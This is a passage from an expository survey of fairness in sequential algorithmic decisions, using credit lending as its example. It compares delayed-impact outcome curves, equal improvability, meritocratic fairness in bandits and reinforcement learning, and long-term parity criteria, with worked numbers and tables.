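| Red approval rate | Repayment probability in the last band approved | Change in mean score | Bank's profit |
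|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | +6.4 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 0.85 | +10.5 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 0.75 | +12.4 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 0.65 | +12.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.55 | +9.4 | −12.5 |
| 60% | 0.45 | +4.5 | −30.0 |
| 70% | 0.35 | −2.6 | −52.5 |

The curve peaks at an approval rate of 30 per cent, because borrowers in the next band repay with probability 0.65, just under 2/3, and so lose points on average. The group's mean score still rises at approval rates below about 66 per cent, stays the same at that rate, and falls above it. Liu and colleagues call this fall *active harm*. They use *relative harm* for cases where a group gains less than it would if the bank maximised profit.

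**Profit maximisation** puts the bank at 20 per cent, to the left of the peak. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, a bank with no fairness constraint never lowers a group's mean score. It may still refuse many people whom a loan would have helped.

Demographic parity can lead a bank to approve so many red applicants that the red group's mean score falls. Suppose nine in ten applicants are blue. Without the constraint, the bank would approve 70 per cent of blue applicants, and the last band approved would repay with probability 0.9. Parity requires one approval rate for both groups. Cutting that rate from 70 to 60 per cent would save the bank 2.25 on each red loan it no longer made, but it would forgo 0.5 on each blue one. Because it would give up nine blue loans for every red one, it would lose 4.5 to save 2.25, so it approves 70 per cent of both groups. In the last red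 band to get loans, 65 per cent of borrowers default and lose 150 points each. The red group's mean score falls by 2.6 points, whereas without the constraint it would have risen by 10.5.

**Equality of opportunity** is often milder. If the bank lends to 79 per cent of the blue applicants who would repay, it must also lend to 79 per cent of the red applicants who would repay. In the table, this means approving about 54 per cent of red applicants. The red group gains about 7 points, which is less than it would have gained under profit maximisation.

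Equality of opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the red group. Suppose the red group consists of very reliable and very unreliable people, with few in between. An unconstrained bank may then already lend to a larger share of the people who would repay in the red group than in the blue group, and equalising the two shares can mean fewer red loans. Demographic parity never has this effect if the bank would otherwise approve a smaller share of red applicants. Liu and colleagues found cases where each criterion helps and the other harms, so neither is always better. But equality of opportunity is the safer choice if the groups' scores differ only by a uniform shift and approving every red applicant who scores above the red average would help the red group.

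### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, which run from 300 to 850. They estimated repayment rates for Black and white borrowers from the data, defining a default as a debt that went unpaid for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. The modelled population was 18 per cent Black and 82 per cent white.

When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned it, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Profit maximisation and equality of opportunity did not, and they had similar effects on that group. When a default cost ten times as much as a repayment earned, none of the policies lowered that score. The bank then needs a repayment probability of about 91 per cent to break even, so it approves fewer white applicants, and parity requires fewer risky loans to Black applicants.

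The scores were real, but the score changes were assumed, and the assumption about refusals matters most. If each refusal lowers the applicant's score by 10 points, the mean score in the table rises most, by 6 points, at a 40 per cent approval rate. It falls by 5.6 points at a 70 per cent rate, so over-lending still does harm. But if a refusal did as much damage as a default, which is one of the settings Wen and colleagues allow, no loan could leave its recipient worse off than a refusal, and the objection would fail. Liu and colleagues argue that a refused application has only a small effect on a US credit score compared with a default. That is a reasonable defence for credit scores, but it does not cover a refused applicant who turns to a more expensive lender.

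### Replies to the objection

In the same model, parity can help the red group. Any red approval rate in the table between 20 and about 46 per cent gives that group a larger gain than profit maximisation does. Whether parity produces a rate in this range depends partly on the sizes of the groups. Suppose the groups are equally large and the top half of blue applicants repay with probability 0.96, so that each loan to them earns the bank 0.8. Raising the common approval rate from 30 to 40 per cent costs the bank 0.75 on each additional red loan, which the earnings from an additional blue loan cover. Raising it from 40 to 50 per cent would cost 1.25 on each additional red loan, which is more than a blue loan earns. The bank therefore settles at 40 per cent, and the red group gains 12 points instead of the 10.5 it gains under profit maximisation. Blue applicants lose out, because their approval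 rate drops from 70 to 40 per cent.

Measurement error can widen the range of approval rates that would help a group more than profit maximisation does. Liu and colleagues prove that a bank that underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores lends to too few of its members, with or without a demographic parity constraint. Under a further condition, the same holds for equality of opportunity. Suppose the bank in the table puts every red applicant's repayment probability 0.1 too low. If it maximises profit, it approves only the top 10 per cent, and the group gains 6.4 points. Raising the approval rate to any level up to about 56 per cent would increase that gain. This is a good argument for parity where there is evidence of such bias, for example when a group's credit files are thin because banks rarely lent to it. The argument does not apply if the scores are accurate or too high.

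Relaxing the constraint may also prevent the harm. In the example with nine blue applicants for each red one, a tolerance of 0.1 lets the bank approve 60 per cent of the red group, whose mean score then rises by 4.5 points instead of falling. A tolerance of 0.25 raises the gain to 10.7 points, just above what profit maximisation achieves. But choosing these tolerances requires knowing the outcome curve, which is the kind of forecast that a per-round test was supposed to make unnecessary.

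Deng and colleagues reply to Liu and colleagues in a footnote, attributing the harm to a mismatch between the institution's reward and the group's well-being and arguing that it is no reason against building per-round constraints into an MDP. This explanation is incomplete, because a lender that cared only about the total rise in everybody's scores could cause the same harm. With nine blue applicants for each red one, raising the common approval rate from 60 to 70 per cent adds nine blue borrowers, who gain 52.5 points each, for every additional red borrower, who loses 71 points on average. The total score rises, so this lender would also choose 70 per cent. The harm comes from tying a small group's approval rate to that of a large group with different prospects.

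The constraint can also greatly reduce the decision-maker's utility. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) use a simplified model of repeated selection to study the *price of fairness*, the share of the best attainable utility lost to a constraint. They prove that the price of short-term fairness can be large even when the two groups are nearly identical, while simple policies of investing in a group can eliminate long-term disparities at a low price.

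Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the comparison between groups. The bank would instead maximise the disadvantaged group's expected score gain within a budget for how much profit it gives up. It would lend up to the peak of the outcome curve or until the budget runs out, whichever comes first. In the table, a budget of 2.5 reaches the peak at 30 per cent, and a budget of 1 allows 24 per cent. This proposal avoids over-lending as long as the forecast is right. However, a regulator could no longer audit the bank from approval rates alone and would have to examine its model of how loans affect people.

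### A per-round test of who could qualify next

Another response is to keep a test for each round but to have it compare people's prospects. Guldogan, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Equal Improvability*, look at the people a system refuses and ask how many of them could qualify with a limited effort. Let f(x) be the score of a person with features x, with approval at 0.5 or above. Their criterion requires

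P( max f(x + Δx) ≥ 0.5 | f(x) < 0.5, group )

to be the same for every group. Here Δx is a change in the person's features, and the maximum covers all changes whose cost is at most δ. Only features that a person can improve and that affect the outcome count, such as income or education. Age does not count, and neither does something a person could change merely to please the system.

Suppose a bank requires a score of 700 and an applicant can gain 50 points with reasonable effort. If 60 per cent of refused blue applicants have at least 650 points and 40 per cent of refused red applicants do, the bank fails the test, even if it approves the same share of each group. Guldogan and colleagues worry that the red applicants would have less reason to try to improve their scores, which could later widen the gap between the groups.

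An older criterion, equal recourse, compares the average effort that refused people in each group would need. A few people who would need extreme effort can dominate that average. When Guldogan and colleagues added 5 per cent extreme outliers to one group in a synthetic dataset, the equal-recourse classifier's error rate on everyone else rose from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent, while the Equal Improvability classifier's stayed at 0.1 per cent.

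They trained classifiers with a penalty for violating their criterion and compared them with ordinarily trained classifiers. They tried three penalties, and the table shows results for the one that did best overall. The gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between any group's rate of improvable refusals and the overall rate.

| Dataset | Error, ordinary | Error, with penalty | Gap, ordinary | Gap, with penalty |
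|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 20,000 people | 22.1% | 24.6% | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| German credit, 1,000 people, by age | 22.0% | 23.7% | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Californian incomes, 195,665 people, by sex | 18.4% | 19.3% | 3.1 | 0.6 |

The penalty removed most of the gap and added one to three errors per hundred people. In simulations over several rounds, the criterion also made the groups' features converge faster than competing criteria did.

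A bank can satisfy Equal Improvability and still approve the groups at very different rates. If it refuses 90 of 100 red applicants and 30 of 100 blue ones, it passes as long as the same share of each refused group, say a third, could qualify with limited effort. A decision log is not enough to run the test, because someone also has to set the effort limit δ and decide how much effort each improvement takes. That effort may differ between groups, for instance if one group lives further from a college.

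The evidence for later benefits depends on a strong assumption about who changes. In a worked example, Guldogan and colleagues measure the distance between two groups' features on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and it starts at 0.125. An error-free classifier raises it to 0.5 after one round, because the refused people who improve have different feature values in the two groups. The Equal Improvability classifier keeps it at 0.125 by lowering one group's cut-off, which means approving unqualified people who make up a sixteenth of the population. Those approvals do no harm in this model, because refused people improve and approved people stay as they are. Liu and colleagues assume instead that refused people stay as they are and unqualified borrowers lose points, in which case the lower cut-off would harm that sixteenth of the population.

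## The view that a worse option should never be preferred

A parity test can require a bank to approve a weaker applicant over a stronger one. *Meritocratic fairness* forbids this. It compares individual options instead of group averages, and it allows any gap in approval rates that results from differences in quality.

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, introduced the idea for *bandit* problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options, or *arms*, whose average rewards it does not know. It sees a reward only for the arm it picks, just as a bank sees repayment only from its borrowers. Suppose the bank has one loan to give each month and k applicants, one from each of k groups. Applicant j submits an application xⱼ, and an unknown function fⱼ gives the expected reward from lending to that person. Joseph and colleagues treat this expected reward, fⱼ(xⱼ),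 as the applicant's quality. If πⱼ is the probability that the bank picks applicant j, then for every pair of applicants in every round

πᵢ > πⱼ only if fᵢ(xᵢ) > fⱼ(xⱼ)

Because the learner works from random data, this condition has to hold throughout with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small, such as 0.05. The bank must give both applicants the same chance until it is confident that one is better, after which it may favour that one.

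Many standard algorithms break this rule by design. They pick the arm with the highest plausible reward, which favours arms with little data. The bonus that Deng and colleagues add for rarely tried combinations works the same way.

*Fairness in Learning* presents an algorithm called FairBandits for applicants without individual features. It keeps a confidence interval for each group, a range that very probably contains the group's true average. Suppose the intervals are 0.50–0.64 for group A, 0.60–0.74 for B and 0.70–0.84 for C. A and B overlap, so they must have equal chances of being chosen, as must B and C. Each group is therefore chosen with probability one third, even though C is clearly better than A. The intervals shrink as data accumulate. Once no chain of overlaps connects A to the leading group, the bank permanently stops choosing A.

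This caution slows learning. An ordinary algorithm can start to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k, while Joseph and colleagues prove that any fair algorithm may need a number proportional to k³. In their hard case, the averages of neighbouring groups are either equal or about 1/(3k) apart. The learner needs on the order of k² observations per group to tell neighbours apart, and until then it must choose evenly among all k groups. With ten groups, a fair learner needs about a hundred times as many rounds as an ordinary one, ignoring constant factors.

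When applicants have individual features, the learning time depends on how those features determine quality. It grows polynomially with the number of features if quality is a weighted sum of them, but it can grow exponentially if quality depends on an unknown list of conditions that must all hold, such as a college degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default.

### Quality as long-run reward

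Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, carried the rule over to MDPs. Judging actions by their immediate reward would stop a firm from favouring an unfamiliar pool of applicants that lowers productivity now but raises it later. They therefore define the quality of action a in state s as Q\*(s, a), the expected discounted return from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. Let L(s, a, h) be the probability that the learner takes action a in state s after history h. The learner is fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

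Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′) implies L(s, a, h) ≥ L(s, a′, h)

for all states, pairs of actions and rounds.

The rule forbids the learner from favouring a worse action but does not require it to favour a better one, so choosing uniformly at random always satisfies it. Some later papers misstate the rule. Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, describe it as requiring the algorithm to be more likely to play better actions. Wen and colleagues write that the optimal policy is always fair under it, whereas Jabbari and colleagues claim only that some optimal policy is. For example, a bank that settles every exact tie in favour of blue applicants loses no profit by doing so, so its policy can be optimal, but it breaks the rule.

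Jabbari and colleagues also define two weaker versions, each with a tolerance α. *Approximate-choice fairness* relaxes the probabilities:

Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a′) implies L(s, a, h) ≥ L(s, a′, h) − α

*Approximate-action fairness* relaxes the comparison of quality:

Q\*(s, a) > Q\*(s, a′) + α implies L(s, a, h) ≥ L(s, a′, h)

With two actions and α = 0.1, the highest probability that the learner may give to the worse action is as follows.

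| | Worse by 0.05 | Worse by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fairness | 50% | 50% |
| Approximate-choice fairness | 55% | 55% |
| Approximate-action fairness | 100% | 50% |

### The cost of learning fairly

Jabbari and colleagues use a chain of n states to show how much exact fairness can slow learning. In each state, one action moves the learner a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, which gives either 0.5 or 1, and the learner has to go there to find out which. If the last state gives 0.5, all actions are equally good and a fair learner must always choose between them with equal probability. The learner cannot rule this out before it reaches the end, so it has to choose this way at every step until it happens to move forward n − 1 times in a row. In a chain of 20 states, this takes about a million steps on average, while a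 learner without the constraint can reach the end in 19.

With k actions, of which only one leads forward, a fair learner needs on the order of kⁿ steps to come close to the best policy. Approximate-choice fairness helps little, because the number of steps still grows exponentially with the length of the chain. With two actions and α = 0.1, the learner may move forward 55 per cent of the time, which cuts the average for 20 states to about 190,000 steps.

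Under approximate-action fairness, the learning time no longer has to grow exponentially with the number of states, but it still grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). This is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks (10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99). The proof uses a chain whose length is proportional to 1/(1 − γ). In a much longer chain, discounting would shrink the effect of the last reward on the first choice to less than α, and the learner could ignore it.

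Jabbari and colleagues give an algorithm, Fair-E³, that satisfies approximate-action fairness. It treats a state as "known" once it has tried enough random sequences of actions from there to estimate the rewards, the transitions and the long-run value of each action. From an unknown state, it takes another random sequence. From a known state, it discards every action whose estimated value is more than α below the best. If the remaining actions give it a good enough chance of reaching an unknown state soon, it uses them to try to reach one. Otherwise, it uses them to collect as much reward as it can. Restricting the actions keeps the exploration fair, because the algorithm never favours a much worse action to gain information.

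The number of steps it needs is at most of the order of

n⁵ · T\* · k^(1/(1−γ) + 5) / [ min(α⁴, ε⁴) · ε² · (1−γ)¹² ]

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε is the permitted shortfall from the best policy, and T\* measures how long a policy must run before its starting state stops mattering. Doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 32, which is polynomial growth. But with only two actions and γ = 0.9, the terms in k and γ alone come to about 3 × 10¹⁶. The real learning time may be far shorter, and the researchers did not try to tighten the bound, but a guarantee of this size is no help to a bank.

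### What the rule protects

The main argument for accepting such drawbacks is that the people a system turns away while it learns are real applicants. Jabbari and colleagues argue that a system allowed to be unfair during learning could badly mistreat them, especially if it never stops learning. Even exempting a small share of decisions could permit discrimination against an equally small group. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026), which still uses this kind of merit ordering, adds that a policy can lose little reward overall while repeatedly disadvantaging the same participants.

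The rule compares options by their rewards, so it also doesn't need the outside similarity metric that Dwork and colleagues found so hard to justify. Some optimal policy always satisfies the rule, so it never forces a bank to give up long-run profit once learning is over. It therefore avoids the over-lending that demographic parity caused in Liu, Dean and colleagues' model. But it doesn't prevent under-lending, because a profit-maximising bank satisfies the rule even if it refuses people whom a loan would help.

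Jabbari and colleagues concede that their rule permits "conditional discrimination". Suppose red and blue applicants are each the better choice half the time. The rule lets a bank always pick the blue applicant when blue is better and toss a coin when red is better. Blue applicants then get 75 per cent of the loans, though the groups are equally good. The rule also compares only actions available at the same moment, so a bank may turn down a red applicant in March and lend to a weaker blue one in April. For these reasons, they present the rule as a necessary but not sufficient condition for fairness.

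Liu, Radanovic and colleagues object that a group with a tiny advantage on average can win every time. In their example, arm 1 always pays 1, while arm 2 pays 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The averages are 1.0 and 0.8, so the learner may always choose arm 1, although arm 2 would do better in 40 per cent of rounds. Their alternative, *calibrated fairness*, requires the learner to choose each arm as often as that arm would turn out best, here 60 and 40 per cent of the time. This lowers the average reward from 1.0 to 0.92, so the policy with the highest average reward no longer counts as fair. They note that their objection no longer applies if the learner knows enough about each individual to remove all uncertainty about quality.

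Another approach makes the chance of selection proportional to merit. *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (2021) does this with a merit function chosen for the application. If merit is the average reward, the two arms are chosen 56 and 44 per cent of the time. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) calls a proportional rule "meritocratic fairness", so the term now covers two criteria that can conflict. For example, always choosing arm 1 satisfies the original rule but violates the proportional one.

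The ban on favouring unfamiliar options can also work against the groups it might be expected to help. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes a hiring study by Li and others, who used records of 88,666 job applications to test an algorithm that favours candidates whose quality is uncertain. The algorithm more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected and raised the quality of the selection. Exact meritocratic fairness would rule out this algorithm, because the algorithm prefers some candidates before it has evidence that they are better. The fair alternative is to choose at random, which a lender or employer may not be legally allowed to do.

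### Whose reward counts as merit

In both the bandit and the MDP version, an applicant's quality is the reward the decision-maker can expect. In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) criticise such fairness definitions for turning an algorithm owner's objective into a moral standard. They prove that an employer who predicts productivity perfectly and maximises profit automatically satisfies equal predictive value. Meritocratic fairness is tied even more closely to the owner's objective. Because it defines quality as *expected* reward, a profit-maximising bank satisfies it even when the bank's predictions are imperfect, as long as it treats exact ties evenly.

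An incomplete objective therefore makes the definition of merit incomplete too. Suppose a bank can make one loan, gains 1 from a repayment and loses 4 from a default. A blue applicant would repay with probability 0.90 and a red one with probability 0.88, so the expected profits are 0.5 and 0.4. The loan is worth 1 to the blue applicant and 3 to the red one, who is poorer. If we ignore later rounds, this fairness definition allows the bank to choose the blue applicant every time. If the bank's reward included the borrower's benefit with a weight above 0.05, the red applicant would be the better option, and always choosing the blue applicant would be unfair.

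The discount factor has a similar effect. In the earlier example of a group whose repayment rate starts at 0.78, lending pays off only if γ is above about 0.83. Once a bank knows the group's prospects, the rule allows it to refuse the group for ever if its γ is 0.8 but not if its γ is 0.9, even though the refused applicants are in the same position in both cases.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, gives an example from employment. A company promotes the staff whom an algorithm expects to contribute most to profits. The algorithm predicts that one Black employee is more likely to have children and another to care for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. The company promotes their white colleagues instead, and an economist testifies that the system does not discriminate, because it maximises profits. The meritocratic rule supports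 the economist's conclusion, since it would protect the two employees only if passing them over reduced the company's profits.

Another of Kasy's examples casts doubt on the claim that the rule is at least a necessary condition for fairness. A university sets different cut-offs in predicted grades to offset the under-representation of minority students, and an auditor calls this biased. If the reward is the student's grades, the policy also violates the meritocratic rule. The university could satisfy the rule by adding representation to its reward, or perhaps by counting later generations, as Heidari and Kleinberg's planner does. But then the policy would be acceptable because of the university's choice of objective, with no help from the fairness rule.

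One possible reply is to define merit separately from the decision-maker's reward. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) argues that experts in the field should determine what the data reveal about a person's merit, and that computer scientists should then derive fair algorithms from their answer. This would let the rule account for things that the bank's objective omits. But the bank's most profitable policy might then violate the rule, so the rule's defenders could no longer argue that fairness and the optimum never conflict. That argument requires measuring merit by the decision-maker's reward.

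Biased rewards are a problem even if everyone agrees on what merit means. In the two original papers, the learner starts without a mapping from features to true quality and estimates it from rewards. Gajane and colleagues list the objection that meritocratic fairness assumes an accurate mapping, which is not quite right for these papers, but the rewards do have to be accurate. If supervisors consistently underrate red employees, more data will only make the learner more confident in a false ranking.

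Gajane and colleagues also object that the rule does not correct past inequities. An applicant whose family could never borrow may really be less likely to repay, and the rule allows the bank to prefer someone else each time. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) examines how selecting the better qualified at every step affects long-term fairness, and argues that static interventions may not be enough.

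## The view that groups should end up equal in the long run

A bank can pass a parity test every month, or always choose the better applicant, and still leave red residents permanently poorer than blue ones. Some researchers therefore judge a policy by how each group fares in the long run. By that standard, it can be fair to treat the groups differently for a few years if this closes a gap that would otherwise last, and unfair to treat them alike if the gap grows.

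Hu and Zhang (2022) give an example from simulated lending in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*. They trained a model to satisfy equality of opportunity, and the direct effect of group membership on its approval rates never exceeded 0.02. But each round's decisions also changed the applicants' finances, and the effect of group membership on approval through those finances grew from 0.08 in the first round to 0.35 in the fifth.

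Equal end states would also remove the conflict between the static criteria, which arises from unequal base rates. If both groups had the same distribution of credit scores, and each score corresponded to the same repayment probability in both, a single cut-off would satisfy all the static group criteria.

Researchers disagree about what should be equal in the long run: the benefits people receive, the share of demand that the system meets, or people's circumstances, such as their credit scores.

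### Equal returns

Wen and colleagues compare the benefits that people receive over time. Let ρ(s, a) be the benefit of action a to an applicant in state s, such as 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. They require

(1 − γ)·E[ Σₜ γᵗ·ρ(sₜ, aₜ) | red ] = (1 − γ)·E[ Σₜ γᵗ·ρ(sₜ, aₜ) | blue ]

The factor 1 − γ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average. With this choice of ρ, each side is a long-run approval rate in which early rounds count more. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) calls the corresponding condition *return parity* and allows the groups' returns to differ by up to ε.

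If the bank knows how applicants' states change, it can find the most profitable policy that meets the condition by solving a linear program. The unknowns are the discounted shares of time that applicants spend in each state receiving each action, much like the occupancy measures that Deng and colleagues use. One set of equations makes these shares consistent with the transitions, and another makes the groups' average benefits equal. When there are too many states to solve the linear program, Wen and colleagues sample many candidate policies, discard those that break the constraint, shift the sampling towards the most profitable of the rest, and repeat. This search may settle on a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

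Some problems have no policy that achieves return parity. For example, if no policy gives red residents a return above 4 or blue residents a return below 5, the gap is always at least 1. But if the benefit depends only on the decision, as it does when every loan counts as 1, a policy that achieves parity always exists, because the bank can give everyone the same chance of a loan.

Wen and colleagues tested their method on simulated applicants based on US credit-score data. White applicants were the majority group, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants were the minority group. The permitted gap was 0.10.

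| Policy | Bank's return | Gap in long-run approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit, ignoring race | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Parity, assuming that decisions do not change applicants | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Parity, allowing for those changes | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same chance of a loan for everyone | 10.00 | 0 |

Cutting the gap by three quarters cost the bank about 0.3 per cent of its return. However, Wen and colleagues chose several parameters by intuition, including how much harm a refusal does, so a real bank might lose much more. The measure also counts loans regardless of whether they help, so it does not detect the over-lending that Liu and colleagues describe.

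### Equal benefit rates

Comparing approval rates round by round can mislead when the number of applicants changes. Suppose a system approves 90 per cent of each group's applicants in round 1 and 10 per cent in round 2, but most of group A applies in round 1 and most of group B in round 2. Group A then has a higher overall approval rate, even though the two groups' rates were equal in each round.

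| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, served out of demand | 90 of 100 | 1 of 10 | 91 of 110 (83%) |
| Group B, served out of demand | 9 of 10 | 10 of 100 | 19 of 110 (17%) |

Each round shows perfect parity, and so does any sum of the rounds' gaps. Yet a member of group A was almost five times as likely to be served. Xu and colleagues therefore add up benefits and demand over time before dividing one by the other. If S is the benefit that group g receives in a round (its *supply*) and D is its demand, the group's *long-term benefit rate* is

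E[ Σₜ γᵗ·S(sₜ, aₜ) ] / E[ Σₜ γᵗ·D(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The disparity is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. Demand is the number of applicants for demographic parity, and the number who would repay for equality of opportunity.

Xu and colleagues also object that a sum of per-round rates gives people in the same group unequal weight. One more approval for group B would raise its rate by 10 percentage points in round 1 but by only 1 point in round 2. A bank that wants to reduce a measured gap therefore has a reason to favour the few who apply in round 1. Xu and colleagues call this *temporal discrimination* and say that Wen and colleagues' criterion has this problem. In Wen and colleagues' own loan model, though, every applicant applies in every round, so demand is constant and the two measures agree.

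To train a policy, Xu and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared disparity from the bank's return. Standard reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, and a ratio of two sums is not itself a sum. They show that an ordinary training method still works if it uses a corrected advantage for each action. For each group, the correction is proportional to

(A_S − z·A_D) / D

where z is the group's current benefit rate and D is now its total demand. A_S and A_D measure how much more supply and demand the action leads to than the policy's average action. Training adds this term for the group with the lower rate and subtracts it for the other. Xu and colleagues report that the method left the smallest disparities of those they compared while keeping rewards high.

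The minus sign in the correction is a weakness because reducing the worse-off group's demand also raises its rate. In the table, one more approval would bring group B to 20 of 110, or 18.2 per cent. Driving away six applicants whom the system would have refused would bring it to 19 of 104, or 18.3 per cent. If refusals discourage people from applying again, as in Palit and colleagues' simulator, a bank can improve its score by deterring applicants.

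### Equal circumstances

Loans matter to people mainly for what they make possible, so another version of the view compares people's circumstances directly. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, take credit scores as their main example. Let μ(x | g) be the share of group g with score x, and P(x, k | g) the probability that a member of g moves from score x to score k in one round under the bank's policy. The target is

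μ(x | red) = μ(x | blue) for every score x

μ(k | g) = Σₓ μ(x | g)·P(x, k | g) for each group g and score k

The second condition makes the distribution *stationary*: people still move between scores, but as many enter each score as leave it.

Rateike and colleagues use a standard theorem about Markov chains to find a suitable policy. If people can eventually get from any score to any other, and do not move in a fixed cycle, the distribution of scores converges to the same stationary distribution wherever it starts. They search for a policy that meets these conditions, produces stationary distributions that satisfy the fairness target, and maximises another objective, such as profit.

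Suppose, as an invented example, that scores are either low or high, and that in each round a low scorer moves up with probability u and a high scorer moves down with probability d. The share of high scorers converges to u/(u + d). If the bank's policy gives both groups u = 0.10 and d = 0.05, both shares converge to two thirds. If the blue group's share starts at two thirds and the red group's at 10 per cent, the gap is initially 57 percentage points and shrinks by 15 per cent each round.

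The same method can be applied to other long-run targets. In one simulation, which used real US credit scores but assumed how they would change, Rateike and colleagues looked for the most profitable lending policy that satisfies equality of opportunity in the stationary state. It earned only slightly less than a policy that maximised profit in every round. A third policy, which enforced equality of opportunity in every round, did so by approving everyone.

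Rateike and colleagues warn that equal scores do not guarantee equal repayment rates or equal access to credit. Because the groups' scores may never match exactly, *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (2024) measures how far apart they are at a chosen time with the *1-Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average change in score that would turn one group's distribution into the other's. If half of red residents score 600 and half 700, while all blue residents score 650, the averages are equal but the distance is 50. According to the paper, changing the decision model alone may not be enough to reach equality.

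Hu and Zhang compare decisions at a final round T, and count only the part of the gap that comes through features that earlier decisions can shape:

P( approval at T | group set to blue ) − P( approval at T | group set to red )

"Set to" means hypothetically changing a person's group membership and letting that change affect the final decision only through those features. Their definition excludes features that a bank may justifiably use and that change only because of outside factors. To meet the target, they train a model, simulate how the population would change under it, retrain on the simulated population, and repeat until the model stops changing. They also limit the direct effect of group membership in every round. Each cell below gives the result in round 1 and then in round 5.

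| Model | Accuracy | Direct effect of group | Effect through finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 91%, 92% | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.34 |
| Equality of opportunity | 83%, 81% | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.08, 0.35 |
| Hu and Zhang's constraints | 80%, 69% | 0.01, 0.00 | 0.04, 0.00 |

Their model closed the gap but made many more mistakes by the end. Part of the gap arose because one group's finances in the simulation improve by 1.0 per round and the other's by 0.2, whatever the bank decides, and the model has to offset that difference. This will seem excessive to people who think a lender should answer only for the harm it causes, but not to those who care about where the groups end up.

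### The cost of reaching equality

A lender may be unable to afford long-run equality. Jabbari and Wang study this in a model like Liu and colleagues' and call a policy fair if the groups' average scores differ by no more than a tolerance α after its decisions take effect. They divide people into four categories, and the last column of the table shows how these apply to the earlier lender. When a borrower repays, this lender gains 1 and the borrower's score rises by 75. When a borrower defaults, the lender loses 4 and the score falls by 150.

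| Category | Expected profit | Expected score | Repayment probability in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | Gain | Rises | 0.8 or more |
| Investment candidates | Loss | Rises | 2/3 to 0.8 |
| Unprofitable and degrading | Loss | Falls | Below 2/3 |
| Extractive candidates | Gain | Falls | Nobody |

The extractive category is empty because Jabbari and Wang keep Liu and colleagues' assumption that the bank's break-even repayment probability is at least as high as the borrower's.

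The price of fairness is the share of the best attainable profit lost to the constraint. In the worst case, it can approach 1 in a single round. Suppose every member of group A would repay, and each loan to the group earns the bank 1 and adds 10 points to the borrower's score. Loans to group B break even and leave its average score unchanged. If group A's average starts 1 point ahead and the gap may not exceed 2 points, the bank can lend to only a tenth of group A and loses 90 per cent of its profit. Holding the stronger group back in this way is a form of levelling down.

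Jabbari and Wang prove that the loss of profit can be just as large when the groups are almost identical. Suppose 99 per cent of each group are unprofitable and degrading, and the other 1 per cent are like the people in the last example. The bank again loses 90 per cent of its profit if the tolerance is 0.02 points. This result applies only if a fair policy may not lend to anyone in the unprofitable and degrading category. Otherwise, the bank could offset group A's gains by making harmful loans to that group's weakest members. The tolerance also has to be very tight, because at 0.11 points or more the constraint does not reduce this bank's profit.

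The price can fall over many rounds, because loans to investment candidates raise their scores until lending to them becomes profitable. Jabbari and Wang analyse a policy that starts by lending to everyone in the two improving categories and keeps lending to those who have never failed. With at least 99 per cent probability, this policy eventually narrows the gap, and its price falls to a level roughly proportional to the initial failure rate.

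The proof works only for borrowers who almost never default. Their default probability must be at most β/(N·x_max), where β is a lower limit on group A's lead among people in the two improving categories, x_max is the highest possible score and N is a large constant. If β is 10 points, x_max is 100 and N is 10, the cap is 1 per cent. A bank loses money on a borrower under that cap only if a default costs more than 99 times what a repayment earns, so hardly any investment candidates in ordinary lending would meet the cap. Each success must also cut the chance of failure by at least two-thirds.

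The tolerance must be at least β plus the gap that remains because of people who never get a loan. A smaller β makes the fairness requirement stricter but also lowers the permitted default rate.

Jabbari and Wang prove a second result without the low-default assumption. In this version, the bank makes several loans to each person before updating that person's score. If a success adds 2 points and a failure removes 2, a horizon of 100 rounds requires about 92 loans per update.

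In both versions, the bank adds up its profits without discounting them, so any fixed initial loss becomes negligible over a long enough period. But a bank that discounts future profits may never recover the loss.

Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds. A policy that maximised expected score growth narrowed the gap and earned more in total than three alternatives. One alternative maximised immediate profit, another maximised immediate profit under a cap on the gap, and the third forced the expected gap to zero in every round. The simulation did not satisfy the assumption about rapidly falling failure rates, so the benefit of investing does not seem to depend on that assumption.

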